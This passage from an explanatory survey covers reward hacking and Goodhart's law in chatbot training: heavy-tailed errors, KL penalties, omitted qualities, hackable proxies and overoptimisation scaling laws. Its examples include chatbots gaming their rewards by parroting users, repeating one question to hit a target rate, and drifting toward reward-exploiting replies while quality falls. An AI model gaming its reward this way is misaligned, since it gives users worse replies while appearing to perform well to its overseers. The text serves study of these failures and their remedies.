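With normal errors, a score of 10 most likely comes from a quality of 5 and an error of 5. That combination has a probability density proportional to $e^{-25}$, compared with $e^{-50}$ for an average reply with an error of 10. With heavy-tailed errors, a single very large error is the more likely explanation. Kwa and colleagues studied a program that accepts only replies scoring above a threshold, as that threshold keeps rising. If the errors are independent of quality and their tail is light enough, expected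 quality grows without limit, provided quality itself has no upper bound. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, expected quality falls back to the average for unselected replies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise found that the tail of the error determines whether extra optimisation is useless or harmful.

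A KL penalty may not help when errors have heavy tails, because a rare change in behaviour adds little to the KL divergence. Suppose the error exceeds $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$, so that one reply in a billion has an error above 1,000. A chatbot that gives such replies 1% of the time raises its average error by about 10 or more, with a KL divergence of 0.15. If one reply in 100,000 had an error above a million, the average would rise by a similar amount, with a divergence of about 0.0003. If the errors were normally distributed with variance 1, the same increase would require a divergence of at least 50. The exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty also breaks down with heavy tails, because its normalising constant $Z$ is infinite.

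This shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues also found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. When they searched for token strings with extreme scores, the best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would have produced a divergence of 13.35 and raised the average reward by about 0.02. However, their search covered only a tiny part of the possible strings.

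Heavy tails can't explain most of the failures in the dialogue experiments either. A rule that counts questions gives a reward of at most 1 per reply, and a cosine cannot exceed 1. The information-flow term of 2016 has no upper limit, but it probably isn't heavy-tailed, because if cosines just above zero are about equally common, the chance that the term exceeds $x$ falls like $e^{-x}$.

### Errors that depend on the reply

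The assumption that errors are independent of quality is more doubtful. For example, a novelty reward makes larger errors on irrelevant replies than on relevant ones.

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, a 2026 paper on choosing among candidate answers, gives a formula that fits this case, although it concerns correct and incorrect answers. Suppose relevant replies have normally distributed scores with mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and irrelevant replies have $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If $\mu_c > \mu_w$ but $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, choosing among a few candidates favours relevant replies, and choosing among many eventually favours irrelevant ones. The best irrelevant score catches up at roughly $n^\star$ candidates, where

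$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

Suppose the scores of relevant replies have mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and those of irrelevant replies have mean 0. The crossover comes at about 3,000 candidates if the irrelevant scores have a standard deviation of 1.25, but at about 7 if it is 1.5. The formula is approximate, especially for small numbers of candidates, but it suggests that the result is sensitive to the spread of scores among bad replies, which designers rarely measure.

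A reward that is correct on average can still fail under optimisation. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the average error is zero at every level of quality, but only middling replies have any error. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling replies, however strict the selection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also drops the assumption that error is independent of quality. In its model, optimisation improves quality when the error is light-tailed but does harm when it is heavy-tailed. Among heavy-tailed errors, the harm grows faster if the tail is somewhat lighter, which is the reverse of the pattern for independent errors.

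### When qualities compete for space

A reward can leave out something people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this case by assuming that people's utility depends on several attributes and rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so nobody can raise every attribute forever. The reward covers only some of the attributes, and the program keeps optimising until it approaches the highest reward possible.

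Under these assumptions, if the process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the program could lower that attribute a little further and use the freed resources to raise one that earns reward. People may still be better off if the gain outweighs the loss. Utility is certain to fall below any given level if two further conditions hold. First, any extreme change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each attribute has diminishing returns. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. The result then holds for any optimisation method. The main example is a recommendation system that rewards advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but omits the diversity of content and the well-being of the community.

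For a chatbot, the limited resource could be the length of a reply. A reply might have exactly 30 words, of which $r$ make it relevant, $n$ add something new and $c$ keep it clear. Its quality is the product $r \times n \times c$, so a reply that lacks any of the three is worthless. The designer forgets clarity and rewards only $r \times n$.

| Words for relevance | Words for novelty | Words for clarity | Reward | Quality |
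|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 18 | 36 | 648 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 13 | 13 | 4 | 169 | 676 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 225 | 0 |

The incomplete reward improves the reply at first, because the original spent too many words on clarity. After the second row, the reward continues to rise while quality collapses. (Quality stops at zero here because clarity can't be negative, so this example doesn't reproduce the unlimited loss in the theorem.)

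The same words can contribute to several qualities. For example, "Did you try the custard tarts?" is relevant, new and clear in six words. A chatbot can also write longer replies, but then the reader's patience is the limit. Competition between qualities matters most once the chatbot has made the easy improvements that raise several of them together.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either holding the omitted attributes constant or revising the reward as training proceeds. A KL penalty does the first very roughly, by discouraging change of any kind. In support of the second, they prove that rewarding the attributes that currently matter most raises utility, as long as the changes are small enough and the program doesn't waste resources. In the first row of the table, one more word of relevance is worth 108 and one more word of clarity is worth 36, so the reward can reasonably omit clarity.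 By the second row, each is worth 100, and the designer should stop training or change the reward.

### Why no imperfect proxy is completely safe

A designer might settle for a crude proxy as long as raising it could never do harm. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, made this idea precise. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected true reward of a policy and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

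$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable.

Their main theorem concerns environments with finitely many states and actions, where the reward depends only on the current state and action. If the available policies include every small adjustment to the probabilities of some policy, an unhackable proxy must rank all the available policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. The result also holds when the choice is limited to policies that are nearly optimal according to the proxy.

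In the paper's example of a cleaning robot, the owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. This proxy is unhackable if the robot always follows a fixed plan, but it becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen every day earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0. Cleaning only the attic, on nine days out of ten, earns an average of 0.9 on both, so the worse policy gets the higher proxy reward. A chatbot also chooses its replies at random, and training adjusts their probabilities by tiny amounts.

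The theorem is less alarming than it may sound, because a single misranked pair of policies makes a proxy hackable, even if the difference is trivial or training would never reach either policy. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict and that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. They also prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists when choosing among a finite number of policies that don't all behave alike. This would apply to a company choosing between ten finished chatbots, though it would still have to find the proxy.

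*Correlated Proxies* (2024) gives a more practical definition of reward hacking: the proxy correlates with the true reward under the starting policy, but optimising it leaves the true reward lower than it was under that policy. The 2020 experiment at MIT seems to meet this definition if users' quality ratings count as the true reward, because training on reward terms associated with upvotes lowered those ratings.

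### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao and colleagues measured how the damage grows with optimisation, using models from the GPT-3 family. They needed thousands of measurements, and human judgments were too expensive at that scale, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels. They then optimised a chatbot's replies against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

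The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score continued to rise. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score $R$ closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data for up to 1,000 candidate replies, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to $d = 0$, where its slope is infinite.

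The first formula peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where its slope is zero. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$, which takes about 1,400 candidates. The score returns to its starting level at $d = 5$, which would take about 200 billion candidates. Selection therefore rarely gets that far, but reinforcement learning can keep moving away from the starting model.

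Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more training data also reduced the damage. A larger chatbot gained less from optimisation but didn't overoptimise more. A KL penalty worked like early stopping, because it made the gold score level off sooner without improving it at any given divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their settings. They attributed the decline in gold score mostly to extremal effects, since independent normal noise could not have caused it.

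The main limitation is that the experiment used a gold model in place of human judges. If people choose flattering replies they later regret choosing, the gold model learns that preference too, and the experiment counts that preference as correct.

Later work found similar curves elsewhere. Moskovitz and colleagues saw a rise and fall in everyday dialogue, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. (That paper used GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard.)

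Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added what the original formulas lacked, a clear role for the amount of data. In their theoretical model, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the proxy and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows. Once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$, more optimisation has nothing left to gain and may do harm. Doubling the data justifies only about 0.69 more divergence.

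They tested the prediction about data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of up to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). The square root of $\log M$ explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gold score with noise-free labels, and about 95% or 96% when noise changed a third of them. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ without the square root fitted almost equally well. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%, so adding data helps slowly. The study did not use human judgments or retrain a chatbot.

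### Four faults and their remedies

These results treat the difference between the proxy and quality as a single quantity, but a designer needs to know its causes. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) distinguishes rewards with the wrong weights, rewards that use the wrong measure for the right concept, and rewards that cover too narrow a range of situations. The dialogue experiments suggest a slightly different division.

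In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the reward fails because it omits a quality. *SocialRL*, for example, scores a reply on six dimensions, none of which is interest. Changing the weights on the six or using a more accurate judge would not reliably fix this. The designer has to add the missing quality, or at least have people check that it isn't getting worse.

Other features, such as the question rate that See and colleagues varied, are useful only up to a point. Always rewarding more of such a feature can do harm, even if the designer measures it perfectly. The designer can avoid this by setting a target for the feature over the whole conversation, or by adding a constraint that stops rewarding it once there is enough.

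Setting a target rate for questions would not have fixed the chatbot that kept asking one question, since it could have asked the same question in exactly 65.7% of its replies. It could satisfy the measure without taking any interest in the user, which Manheim and Garrabrant call metric manipulation. DialoGPT's parroting is another case, and so is a language model that meets a written criterion in form only. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which even a small reward for a step on the way to a goal can make it optimal to stay at that step forever. The designer can use a measure that is hard to satisfy without the intended quality, such as how much new information a question obtains, or let the program choose only among replies that an untrained chatbot wrote.

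Finally, a correlation may hold only in the original data. In Ghandeharioun and colleagues' study, similarity correlated with higher ratings, but rewarding similarity in other experiments did not make replies seem more relevant. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model may learn that longer is always better.

The remedy for a broken correlation is to collect new ratings of the trained chatbot's replies and refit the reward. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing the same amount of reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds $\beta d \log k$ to the final gold score. This offsets part of the decline but doesn't remove ordinary noise, and refitting the weights can't make the reward account for a quality that none of its terms measures.

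A single reward can have several of these faults. A chatbot can also satisfy the similarity reward directly, for example, by copying the user.

### When moderate optimisation helps

Imperfect proxies often work, which is one objection to this theory. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method behind most current chatbots, points out that no universally good reward function for chatbots exists, yet training on a proxy has made them better to use. By Skalse and colleagues' count, four of the nine faulty rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* did not lead to reward hacking. The repetition penalty used by See and colleagues improved every human rating.

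It is possible to say exactly when more optimisation helps, at least for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. Let $q$ be quality, $r$ the reward and λ = 1/β, with β now the strength of the penalty, so that a larger λ means stronger optimisation. The policy is $\pi_\lambda(y) \propto p(y)e^{\lambda r(y)}$, and differentiating its average quality gives

$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,E_\lambda[q] = \text{Cov}_\lambda(q, r)$$

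Quality rises as long as the better of the chatbot's current replies tend to earn more reward. A positive correlation between quality and reward in the starting model's replies guarantees only that the first small training steps improve quality.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a small example to which this formula can be applied. A chatbot has three possible replies. It gives a good reply (quality 0.9, reward 0.62) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (quality 0.6, reward 0.48) 49% of the time, and a bad one that exploits the reward (quality 0.4, reward 0.64) 2% of the time.

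| Strength of KL penalty, β | Share of bad reply | Average reward | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2% | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 4% | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.035 | 7% | 0.62 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 23% | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 69% | 0.63 | 0.55 |

Training mostly replaces mediocre replies with good ones until few mediocre replies remain, and then mostly replaces good replies with bad ones. The average reward barely changes between the third and last rows, so a designer who watched only the reward would miss the decline in quality.

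*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three possible patterns besides gain followed by loss: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. Steady improvement is most plausible when the best level of a feature is at or near its limit, as with repetition, or when the errors are independent and light-tailed.

A designer could have people rate the current chatbot's replies at intervals and stop optimising when the ratings no longer rise with the reward. This takes many ratings, because ratings in the dialogue experiments were often too noisy to distinguish one chatbot from another. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested a cautious stopping rule that prevented any decline in all of its simulated environments, but the rule missed between 10% and 44% of the achievable reward on average.
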